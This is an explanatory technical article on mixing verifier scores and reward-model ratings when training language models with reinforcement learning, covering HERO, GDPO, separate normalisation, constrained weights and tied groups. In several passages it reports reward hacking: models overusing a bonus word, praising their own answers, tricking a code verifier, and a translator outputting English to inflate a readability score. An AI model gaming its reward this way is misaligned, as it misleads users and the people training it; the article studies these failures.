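Starting from an untrained base model can't fully explain the disagreement with the Meta experiment. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on chat, its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 47.2. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used the same starting model as the Meta team and prompts that came mostly from WildChat. They first had the model imitate answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.8. Reinforcement learning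 on chat then raised it to 50.6.

This leaves the reward model and the length of training as likely causes. The two studies that found no damage used reward models from the Skywork family, whereas the Meta team used Athene. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained for only 120 steps, and Yin and colleagues for 60 rounds of four updates each, while the Meta team's chat-only run lasted up to 1,500 steps. Over-optimisation during the longer run could explain the difference in results, but no one has yet tested this by changing only the length of the run.

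Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may itself recognise correct reasoning, which would explain why it could replace the verifier on mathematics problems with so little loss in performance. Unlike the reward models in the QuALITY experiment, theirs had access to everything needed to judge the answer.

Bhaskar and colleagues did find that chat training made a model worse at following some instructions that are easy for a program to check but hard for a reward model. The IFEval benchmark contains such instructions, for example "do not use commas". A stray comma doesn't make a reply look worse, as a faulty calculation does. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 on IFEval at the start, 70.8 after the imitation stage and 61.2 after chat training. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a reply has followed such an instruction.

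### How much of each?

Yin and colleagues also trained models with chat making up none, half or all of the prompts. A verifier scored mathematics and a reward model scored chat. The model trained on half chat kept all of the MATH500 gain from training on mathematics alone. On AlpacaEval it gained 42 points over the starting model, compared with 57 for the chat-only model.

The 15-point gap seems to come from the mixed model having less chat training, rather than from interference between the two signals. In the mixed run, the reward model scored about 30,700 chat answers, half as many as in the full chat-only run. Yin and colleagues also did a chat-only run with 3,000 prompts, which involved the same number of chat answers as the mixed run. It scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval, and the mixed model scored 46.5, so the mathematics half seems to have neither helped nor hurt chat performance.

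Yin and colleagues also conclude that using a verifier instead of the reward model for the mathematics half slightly improves scores on competition mathematics. This improvement looks like noise. They trained the version with a single reward model twice, and the table shows the run that did worse on mathematics. The other run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, practically the same as with the verifier. The verifier's lower AlpacaEval score is stronger evidence of a real difference, because both runs with the single reward model scored at least six points higher.

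Other experiments with equal shares of chat and mathematics also preserved most of the gain in mathematics. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a model on alternating batches of the two for 120 steps. It gained 5.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 5.9 for a model trained only on mathematics. In chat, it made 88% of the chat-only model's gain on WildBench, a set of demanding user requests with a grading guide for each, but only 41% of its gain on AlpacaEval.

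*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares training Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 10,000 mathematics problems with training it on an equal mix of mathematics and open-ended problems of the same total size. When a reward model scored the open-ended half of the mix, the MATH500 score fell only from 68.0 to 67.0, and the average on open-ended tests rose from 22.6 to 28.2. Replacing the reward model with a score based on reference answers raised the two scores to 67.8 and 30.7.

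None of these experiments compares shares such as 10% and 25%, so we don't know how little of one kind of task is enough to preserve a skill. Equal shares are a common default. *CARE-RL* (2026) uses 8,000 prompts each for mathematics, chat and instruction following so that no domain dominates by quantity. The joint-training baseline in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) puts equal amounts of four domains in every batch.

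Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal influence. On about half of the mathematics problems in the Meta team's joint run, the policy's answers were all right or all wrong, which left no pair of right and wrong answers to learn from. The team therefore used twice as many mathematics prompts as chat prompts. When the algorithm uses the scores directly, the signal whose scores vary more can also dominate the updates unless training corrects for the difference. Yin and colleagues divided their reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's, and *CARE-RL*'s simplest baseline normalises advantages separately for each domain.

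### Which should come first?

If a developer trains in stages, the Meta results favour putting mathematics last. The results from Riverside are less clear. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics and then on chat, the MATH500 score reached 83.2, the highest of all their runs with this model. In the opposite order it was 80.4. Training on mathematics after chat also lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, whereas it raised that score in the Meta experiment. Arena-Hard scores were about 80 in both orders.

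At Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, tried to predict the best order in advance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on code, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. Programs checked the first three, and a language model judged the writing by comparing pairs of replies. Four tasks can come in 24 different orders, but the prediction requires only one separate training run per task. From these runs, the team measured how training on each task affected the score on every other:

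$$\text{transfer from A to B} = \log(\text{score on B after training on A}) - \log(\text{score on B before})$$

They assume that training on a task brings its score to the level of the single-task run, and that each later task multiplies that score by a fixed factor. Tasks should therefore come last if they do little harm to others, or even help them, but would lose their own gains during later stages. In practice, the method adds up the transfers for each order and picks the order with the highest total.

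For the Huawei tasks, it recommended training on code first, then mathematics, general questions and writing. Training in this order beat joint training by 6.2% on average. On general questions, for example, the score was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for joint training.

The method is meant to give different answers for different models and tasks, so putting writing last need not contradict the Meta results. Applied to the Meta team's single-task scores, it recommends putting mathematics last, because chat training multiplied the MATH500 score by 0.74 while mathematics training multiplied the AlpacaEval score by 1.13. For that order, it predicts an AlpacaEval score of 71.0, close to the actual 71.9. For the reverse order, it predicts a MATH500 score of 43.3, but the actual score was 33.3. The predicted direction is right, but the long chat stage did more harm than a short one would suggest.

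The assumption of fixed factors fails badly for a model that starts with almost no skill at a task. Qwen3-4B-Base began with an AlpacaEval score of 4.3, and mathematics training raised it to 29.9, about seven times as high. Multiplying the chat-only score by seven gives a win rate above 400%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can predict impossible scores and present it as a rough guide.

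Li and colleagues also found that training on writing made the policy's output more varied, while training on mathematics and code made it less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in mathematics and a smaller one in chat. Li and colleagues take their finding as support for training on writing last. It could also support training on writing first, because a judge has little to choose between when the policy gives nearly the same reply every time. Their comparison of training orders is better evidence for putting writing last than their explanation based on variety.

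### Does reasoning learned for chat differ from reasoning learned for mathematics?

Models trained with a verifier often learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. Bhaskar and colleagues asked whether a preference reward could teach a similar habit for essays, emails and meal plans. In their method, the model writes a plan and then a reply, and the reward model scores only the reply. For comparison, they also trained a matching version of each model that answered directly.

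Planning helped with chat. The version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that planned scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval, and its twin scored 45.6. A related model's plans averaged only about 260 tokens, but cutting them off before 128 tokens lowered its AlpacaEval score from 52.3 to 44.9, below its twin's score. Scoring the plan together with the reply also made the model worse, apparently because the reward model was bad at evaluating plans.

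This kind of planning didn't help with mathematics. On MATH-500, the version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that planned scored 45.2, compared with 50.6 for the version that didn't. Reasoning learned from mathematics didn't help with chat either. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a planning model only on mathematics with a verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.7 to 28.5. Training the same starting model on chat with the reward model raised the score to 52.3.

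They also compared their models with well-known reasoning models trained on mathematics and found large gaps on chat and creative writing. Several of those models had also been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so the gaps can't be attributed to the verifier alone. Two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B without an imitation stage allow a fairer comparison. The one trained on chat scored 54.0 on AlpacaEval, against 35.4 for the one trained on mathematics, but their creative writing scores were nearly equal (54.0 and 53.2).

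These results show that each kind of reasoning works best on the tasks it was learned for. The reward and the prompts changed together, so the results don't show which made the difference. The grid of runs from Riverside suggests that the prompts matter a great deal. With the same reward model, switching from mathematics to chat prompts added 27 points on AlpacaEval, whereas replacing the verifier with the reward model on mathematics prompts added only four. This evidence is indirect, because Yin and colleagues trained without long reasoning.

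Bhaskar and colleagues found that before reinforcement learning, their best model's plans tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. Afterwards, the plans more often listed the constraints first, grouped related ideas and returned to revise earlier parts. They used GPT-4.1-mini to identify these traits by comparing plans for the same prompts. This analysis compared the model before and after preference training, not models trained on the two different rewards, so training with a verifier might encourage some of the same habits.

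The study also had people rank replies to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the planning version of Llama-3.1-8B to its twin 62% of the time. This agrees with the AI judges, but if the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time.

Planning also sped up one form of reward hacking. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus to the reward whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the planning model used the word in 96% of its replies and the direct model in 19%, but by step 100 both were at about 95%. Without the bonus, the direct model added more bullet points, while the planning model more often praised its own answer or ended with an offer to continue the conversation.

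## What goes wrong when the two scores are added, and how can it be prevented?

In the experiments with mathematics and chat, each answer received only one kind of score. Tulu 3 added both scores on the same answers and got worse results than with the verifier alone.

### Four answers to one problem

Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same mathematics problem. The verifier passes two and fails two. A reward model rates all four between 0 and 1. It gives its highest rating to a wrong answer with a confident, well-organised argument, and its lowest to a correct answer with hardly any explanation. The table shows each answer's advantage (its total score minus the group average) for two values of the rater weight λ.

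| Answer | Outcome | Rating | Advantage with λ = 1 | Advantage with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Clear, correct | 1 | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Persuasive, wrong | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Clumsy, wrong | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 |

With λ = 1, training makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong answers less likely. With λ = 3, it reinforces the persuasive wrong answer almost as strongly as the clear correct one, and it discourages the plain correct one. The two answers change places where their total scores are equal:

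$$1 + 0.2\lambda = 0.9\lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

The trouble starts a little before this crossing point, at λ = 1.25, where the persuasive wrong answer's advantage (0.4λ − 0.5) becomes positive even though the answer still ranks below both correct ones. The plain correct answer's advantage (0.5 − 0.3λ) stays positive until λ reaches about 1.67. When λ is above 3.33, the persuasive wrong answer outranks even the clear correct one.

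A wrong answer outscores a correct one when its rating is higher and λ times the gap between their ratings is greater than 1. If ratings always lie between 0 and 1, any λ below 1 prevents this. But most reward models have no fixed scale. If the ratings of two answers can differ by 10 points, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one even with λ = 0.2. A weight that was safe at the start can also become unsafe if over-optimisation widens the gap between ratings.

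Wrong answers sometimes get high ratings in practice. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) scored sampled answers to GSM8K problems and found that the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially. Some correct answers scored lower than incorrect answers to the same problem.

### Sorting by the verifier first

One remedy is to use ratings only to distinguish between answers that got the same result from the verifier. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called HERO.

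HERO first splits the group into answers that passed and answers that failed. It then rescales the ratings within each class. Let $q$ be an answer's position between the lowest rating in its class ($q=0$) and the highest ($q=1$). The new score is:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1-\beta+2\beta q & \text{if the answer passed}\\ -\alpha+2\alpha q & \text{if it failed}\end{cases}$$

α and β set how far a rating can move the score of a failing or a passing answer. With both at 0.05, the four answers in the example score 0.95, 1.05, 0.05 and −0.05, and their advantages are +0.45, +0.55, −0.45 and −0.55. The clear correct answer still scores higher than the plain one, but the persuasive wrong answer no longer gains from its high rating at the expense of the correct answers.

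The lowest possible score for a passing answer is 1 − β, and the highest for a failing answer is α. So every passing answer outranks every failing one when

$$1-\beta > \alpha, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \alpha+\beta<1.$$

Tao and colleagues' definition allows each number to be as high as 1, so the guarantee holds only because they chose small values. If both were 0.6, the plain correct answer would score 0.4 and the persuasive wrong answer would score 0.6.

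Even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, a wrong answer can still have a positive advantage. Suppose a group of 16 has one correct answer, one highly rated wrong answer and 14 wrong answers near the bottom of the scale. With α = β = 0.05, the group average is about 0.02. The highly rated wrong answer scores 0.05, slightly above average, so training reinforces it a little. The effect is tiny compared with that in the four-answer example.

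The rescaling also discards how far apart the ratings are. The ratings of the two correct answers in the example differ by 0.4, but the answers would still score 0.95 and 1.05 if their ratings differed by 0.004. HERO therefore treats even a small difference in rating as meaningful.

In the last step, HERO multiplies all of a prompt's scores by a weight that depends on how widely its ratings spread:

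$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(s-\bar{s})}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompt's ratings, $\bar{s}$ is a running average of $s$ over earlier prompts, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes between its minimum and maximum. Tao and colleagues give a minimum of 0.5 and a maximum of 2 in their main text, but 0.4 and 3 in their appendix. They reason that a wide spread of ratings indicates a difficult prompt from which the policy has more to learn.

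However, the weight is the same for every answer to a prompt, so if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the weight cancels out and doesn't affect the updates. Tao and colleagues report that weighting raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems. The difference is about ten problems, which could easily be chance.

### How well did HERO work?

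In the main experiment, Tao and colleagues briefly trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate its own correct answers. They then trained copies of it on 2,000 math problems with easily checked answers. One copy learned only from the verifier, one only from the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, and one from HERO.

They tested the copies on six benchmarks. A program can easily check the answers on four of them, but often can't on the other two, which have answers such as lists of solutions or formulas that can be written in several ways. For those two, GPT-4o compared the copies' answers with reference answers.

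| Training reward | Average on easy-to-verify tests | Average on hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Tao and colleagues also tried plain weighted sums of the verifier's and reward model's scores, giving the verifier 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. On HardVerify-Math, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4, which was no clear improvement on the verifier alone (61.0) and well below HERO (73.2).

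Those three weightings correspond to λ = 9, 1 and about 0.11. At λ = 0.11, a wrong answer gets a higher total than a correct one only if its rating is more than nine points higher. That margin isn't a reliable safeguard, because AceMath's scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. In one of the team's other runs, the average rose above 40.

Most of HERO's gain on HardVerify-Math seems to come from distinguishing between failing answers. A version that graded only the failing answers and gave every passing answer the same score reached 68.4, compared with 62.2 in the comparison run. Tao and colleagues suggest that grading the failures helps the policy learn from different kinds of error. Some of these "failures" were probably correct answers that the verifier had rejected. Rating answers within the passing and failing groups also gives the policy something to learn from when all its answers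 pass or all fail.

Some of HERO's lead also reflects the weakness of the rule-based verifier. When the team replaced it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that judged whether answers were correct, training on its verdicts alone brought the hard-to-verify average to 62.5. HERO still led, but by less than half the previous margin. With OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a weaker starting model, HERO averaged 32.6, compared with 30.3 for the verifier and 28.7 for the reward model. HERO came last of the three on HardVerify-Math, so its higher average came from the other test.

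These results were obtained with AceMath, a graded scorer built for mathematics and trained on problems with checkable answers, so they don't show how HERO would work with human taste. AceMath usually agrees with the verifier. Tao and colleagues calculated how often it scored a passing answer above a failing one in groups from one training step, and the median was 92%. In the four-answer example, the passing answer scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs, or 25%. A reward model trained on people's preferences in chat might disagree with the verifier more often, which would make the sorting step more important and the ratings less useful for judging mathematical work.

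### What if the verifier is wrong?

HERO relies on the verifier to put each answer in the right class. To see how often this happens, Tao and colleagues had three models answer the 250 HardVerify-Math problems and tested several verifiers on the 750 answers. Recall is the share of correct answers that a verifier passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

| Checker | Recall | False-positive rate |
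|---|---|---|
| math_reward, a strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify, as included in the verl training software | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| math_verify, the separate library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| General-verifier, a language model | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath, passing scores of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath, passing scores of at least 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% |
| AceMath, passing scores of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

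The rules almost never passed a wrong answer, but they rejected many correct ones because their format differed. Even the best rule rejected almost a third of the correct answers. AceMath accepted more correct answers only by passing many more wrong ones. This supports using it to refine the verifier's decisions rather than to make them.

A false rejection can do considerable damage in HERO. If the verifier wrongly rejects the clear correct answer in the example, the four scores become 0.95, 0, 0.05 and −0.05, and the clear answer's advantage falls from +0.55 to −0.24. Its good rating hardly helps, because HERO keeps every failing answer within 0.05 of zero. A plain sum with λ = 1 would also discourage the clear answer, giving it an advantage of −0.15, and would reinforce the persuasive wrong one.

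The opposite mistake is worse. If the verifier wrongly passes the persuasive answer, HERO compares it with the two correct ones, and its high rating gives it the top score of 1.05. Even if the reward model had rated it poorly, it would still have scored at least 0.95, because the limits that protect correct answers from a bad rating apply to any answer the verifier passes.

HERO helped less when the training problems were harder to verify. Tao and colleagues also trained on 2,000 problems for which a model's sampled solution had failed the verifier's check. HERO then averaged 56.5 on the hard-to-verify tests, against 54.2 for the verifier alone and 53.7 for the reward model alone. Its lead over the verifier was 2.3 points, compared with 9.2 after training on easily checked problems. On HardVerify-Math, it did no better than the reward model. False rejections may not explain all of the drop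 in HERO's lead, because a solution can also fail the check when the problem is too hard for the model.

Removing the verifier would be risky too. In a separate run on hard-to-verify problems, the average score from the AceMath reward model rose from below 5 to more than 30 in the first 100 steps. Between steps 50 and 100, accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to less than 20%, and by step 150 it was close to zero. Accuracy did not collapse this way when the same reward model was used on easily checked problems.

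Another option is to multiply the two scores, so that an answer must do well on both to earn a high reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) does this with a verifier and a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the model's answers from human demonstrations. On a coding task where the policy could easily learn to trick the verifier, multiplication worked much better than addition, because the reward fell to zero once the discriminator recognised the trick, whereas under addition the trick still earned the verifier's point. On a bug-fixing task, the choice made little difference.

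Multiplication works here because the two scorers make different mistakes. It wouldn't help if a reward model trained on human ratings gave a high score to the same false answer that the verifier passed. Multiplication also means that a zero from the reward model cancels a pass from the verifier, so a correct answer in an unusual style could lose its whole reward.

### Giving each score equal influence

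HERO solves the problem of scale by limiting the ratings. Another approach is to put both scores on a common scale before adding them. For each score, the trainer subtracts the group average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{outcome}-\text{average outcome}}{\text{spread of outcomes}} + w\,\frac{\text{rating}-\text{average rating}}{\text{spread of ratings}}$$

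*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposes normalising each score separately, then adding them with equal weights. The usual method adds the scores first and normalises only the total. The paper proves that, if the two scores are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is then its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy mostly learns to raise the second score. Separate normalisation brings both correlations to about 0.71.

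The team showed the effect by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One score measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability score varied more. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

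With separate normalisation, readability rose only to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations to the starting model's in 68.8% of comparisons, while it preferred those from ordinary GRPO to the starting model's in 35.6%. Both training scores came from automatic measures rather than human raters, so this too is evidence about mixing imperfect scorers.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) developed the same idea further. It normalises each score within its group, adds the results and then normalises the sum across the batch, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

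Liu and colleagues also point out that normalising only the total can lose information. Suppose two answers face two pass-or-fail tests, and the first answer fails both. Ordinary GRPO gives the second answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, because it divides by the gap between the totals. Under GDPO, the second answer's advantage before the batch step is twice as large when it passes both tests as when it passes one.

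In five runs with a small Qwen model that learned to call software tools, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of calls correctly, compared with 76.3%. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation did no better than standard GRPO, reaching 29.3% accuracy and never learning the format.

Other studies support separate normalisation. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared normalising each reward before adding them with adding them first, using rewards based partly on a model's certainty about its own answers. Accuracy stayed near its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and slowly declined when the rewards were added first. These rewards also didn't come from people.

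### Equal influence can be too much

In the four-answer example, separate normalisation makes things worse. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ratings one of about 0.27, so giving them equal influence multiplies the ratings by 1.83 relative to the outcomes. This is the same as setting λ = 1.83 in a plain sum, which is above the crossing point of 1.43. The advantages become −0.10, +1.37, +0.46 and −1.73, so training reinforces the persuasive wrong answer (+0.46) and discourages the plain correct one (−0.10).

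A smaller weight on the ratings would help. At weights below about 0.78, the plain correct answer again ranks above the persuasive wrong one, and below 0.68 the wrong answer's advantage is negative. These limits apply only to this group, because ratings in another group may be more or less spread out.

Nearly tied ratings cause the most trouble. Suppose the reward model rates the four answers 0.49, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.50. These differences may be meaningless, but dividing by their tiny spread gives them as much influence as the difference between right and wrong. The persuasive answer gets an advantage of +0.34 and the plain correct one gets −0.34, even though a simple sum with λ = 1 would have ranked them correctly by a wide margin. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that this kind of division amplifies noise in the updates, more so as the rewards' variance shrinks.

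Separate normalisation doesn't correct for overlap between the scores either. If both reward the same quality, the sum counts it twice. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards. When it is combined with GDPO, though, it multiplies all of a batch's advantages by the same number, which changes the size of the update but can't make the persuasive answer's positive advantage negative.

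Liu and colleagues found that adjusting weights did not reliably put correctness first when the other reward was easier to earn. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics and added a reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. With GDPO, the share of AIME answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 53.1%. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on answer length, and only a reduction to 0.25 clearly made the model keep to the limit less strictly.

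It worked better to gate the length reward, so that the policy earned it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit. With the same gate but ordinary GRPO instead of separate normalisation, accuracy was 53.3% and 29.2% of answers were too long. In this experiment, the gate and separate normalisation worked best together.

GDPO with a gate gives the four answers advantages of +1.00, +2.63, −1.82 and −1.82 before the batch step. The ranking is right, but the persuasive and clumsy wrong answers now get the same advantage. This removes the distinctions between failing answers that seemed to produce most of HERO's gain.

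*What Broke & Why* describes a softer gate for an agent that searches for information. A plain sum had allowed extra rewards for qualities such as low cost to pay out on wrong answers. The repair multiplies these rewards by a measure of correctness:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(F_1)\cdot(\text{extra rewards})$$

F₁ measures how closely the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. Multiplying by F₁ removes the extra rewards when F₁ is 0. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, wouldn't do this alone because it is 0.5 at that point. A partly correct answer can still earn some of the extra rewards, which gives a learner more information than a strict pass-or-fail gate. But if the reference is incomplete, a good answer that differs from it gets both a lower F₁ and smaller extra rewards.

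### Setting a floor or a ceiling

A trainer may find it easier to say how good one score must be than to choose its weight. For example, the goal could be to make answers as pleasant as possible while getting at least 90% of them right. In mathematical terms:

$$\text{maximise average rating} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{success rate} \ge \text{floor}$$

The usual way to train towards such a goal is to add the two scores with a weight that changes during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written μ here:

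$$\text{reward} = \text{rating} + \mu\cdot\text{outcome}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(\text{floor} - \text{success rate})\big)$$

The small number η sets how fast the weight μ changes. When the success rate is below the floor, μ rises and correctness counts for more, and once the rate is above the floor, μ falls. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) shows this pattern in a run that rewarded helpful answers while limiting harmful ones. The weight rose while the harm score was over the limit and fell afterwards. A looser limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful.

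In the four-answer example, the plain correct answer ranks above the persuasive wrong one whenever μ is greater than 0.7. This threshold is the reciprocal of the earlier crossing point, because the adjustable weight is now on the outcome. But half of the answers are already correct, so if the floor is 40%, μ can fall to zero, leaving only the ratings. The persuasive wrong answer then has the highest advantage, +0.4, and training reinforces it until the success rate drops towards 40%. A floor therefore controls how many answers are right on average, but still allows persuasive wrong answers up to that limit.

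A ceiling on the reward addresses over-optimisation instead. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which a higher reward stops improving quality, and used it as a limit. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic text measures in place of human judgement.

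They tried three kinds of limit:

| Limit on each reward | What the policy tries to do |
|---|---|
| Floor | Stay close to the starting model while earning at least the target |
| Ceiling | Maximise the combined reward without exceeding the target |
| Exact target | Stay close to the starting model while hitting the target |

The floor and the exact target worked best, with the exact target slightly ahead at the end. The ceiling did worse, apparently because maximising a reward while also keeping it under a limit made training unstable. Training was also more stable with exact targets than with fixed weights when it lasted three times as long.

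The targets are hard to set. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, and because the two rewards were correlated, the best target for one depended on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure true quality during training to find the right targets, which a trainer could do by occasionally asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method with a language-model reward model and again needed a second, more trusted model to find the limit.

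The standard method's mathematical guarantees are also limited, because they cover only the average of all the policies produced during training. The last policy, which a developer would release, may still swing around the target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this problem for training that requires minimum scores on several human preferences.

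### Learned weights with separate normalisation

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) use changing weights and normalise each score separately. They argue that separate normalisation matters when weights change because, if the trainer normalises only the total, changing one weight also changes the influence of every other score.

The four answers show how. Raising λ from 1 to 3 increases the standard deviation of the total from 0.47 to 0.79. After division, the ratings have only 1.8 times as much influence as before instead of three times, and the outcomes lose 40% of theirs. An automatic rule that adjusts the weights would therefore get a different effect from the one it was designed for. With separate normalisation within the group, tripling the weight on the ratings triples their influence and leaves the outcomes' contribution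 alone. (Girgis and colleagues make all the weights add up to 1, so raising one does lower the others, but by a known amount.)

Girgis and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K with a reward for short answers and minimum rates for correctness and proper formatting. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 88.7% of answers were correct, against 76.8% with GDPO. GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens, compared with 257 for their method, so GDPO seems to have made answers shorter but less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GDPO, because Liu and colleagues recommend a gate for this problem and Girgis and colleagues don't mention using one in their baseline. An older constrained method, which trains an extra network to predict rewards, reached 89.1% with longer answers.

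The same team's driving experiment shows how a strict gate can fail. A model planned routes in recorded and artificial traffic scenes, and the benchmark's score combined progress and comfort with safety rules, such as staying on the road. Breaking any rule set the whole score to zero. Training directly on this score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 in the recorded scenes. Treating the main rules as constraints, with a target of 99% compliance, raised it to 0.774. The constrained policy made less progress along its routes but left the road much less often. Girgis and colleagues think the strict gate did badly because it gave the same zero to failures of different severity, such as a plan that strayed slightly off the road and one that also hit another car.

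## Why do learners with different abilities take different lessons from the same feedback?

The strict gate in the driving experiment would have mattered less for a model that seldom broke a rule. In other reward mixes too, two learners with the same scorers and rater weight can learn from different parts of the reward because one passes the verifier more often.

### When every answer passes or every answer fails

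In a tied group, where all answers pass or all fail, the outcome score cancels out of the advantage and leaves only the ratings. If a learner passes a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is tied is:

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, the formula gives these shares:

| Success rate | All eight pass | All eight fail | Tied in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
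| 20% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The formula assumes that the answers pass or fail independently. This is reasonable when a policy samples each answer separately for one prompt, but $p$ must be the success rate on that prompt. If $p is instead an average over many prompts, the formula can miss most of the tied groups. Suppose a learner passes half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%, but 66% of its groups are tied.

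Verifier errors can also give every attempt in a group the same score. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that these errors tend to cluster within a group. In one study, the correlation between errors across eight attempts was 0.53, although prompt difficulty may explain part of it. For example, a verifier that rejects the learner's usual way of writing fractions could mark all eight attempts wrong even if they were correct.

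### A small rater weight can act at full strength

The next result is a derivation from GRPO's formula, not an experimental finding. Every answer in a tied group has the same outcome score $o$, so its total is $o+\lambda r_i$, where $r_i$ is its rating. Let $\bar r$ be the group's average rating and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of its ratings. The totals then have a standard deviation of $\lambda\sigma_r$, and standard GRPO divides by it:

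$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{(o+\lambda r_i)-(o+\lambda\bar r)}{\lambda\sigma_r}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

The weight λ cancels, so a trainer who sets it to 0.01 to keep the ratings' influence small gets the same advantages in these groups as one who sets it to 100.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to correctness. In a group with four passes and four failures, a rating one standard deviation above average adds about 0.04 to an answer's advantage. In a tied group it adds 1, or 25 times as much.

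The weight λ cancels because standard GRPO divides the total by its own spread. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its advantage in a tied group is $\lambda(r_i-\bar r)$ and a small weight stays small. Normalising each score separately also preserves the weight. Even in standard GRPO, the cancellation isn't quite exact, because programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The weight matters again if the weighted ratings are nearly as small as that constant.

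Gated rewards affect learners at the two ends of the table differently. If a gate gives zero to every failing answer, a group in which all eight answers fail has no differences in reward, so the learner learns nothing from it. If all eight pass, every answer keeps its rating and λ cancels as before. A learner that succeeds 5% of the time therefore learns nothing from two thirds of its groups, while for one that succeeds 90% of the time, the ratings still have their full effect in 43% of groups. HERO's limits α and β also cancel in tied groups, so they don't keep the ratings' influence small there.

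Another option is to leave out tied groups. Gupta and Joshi mention a method, DAPO, that discards groups in which all the answers have the same reward. If the trainer applied this filter to the verifier's scores before adding the ratings, the ratings would affect training only in groups with both passes and failures.

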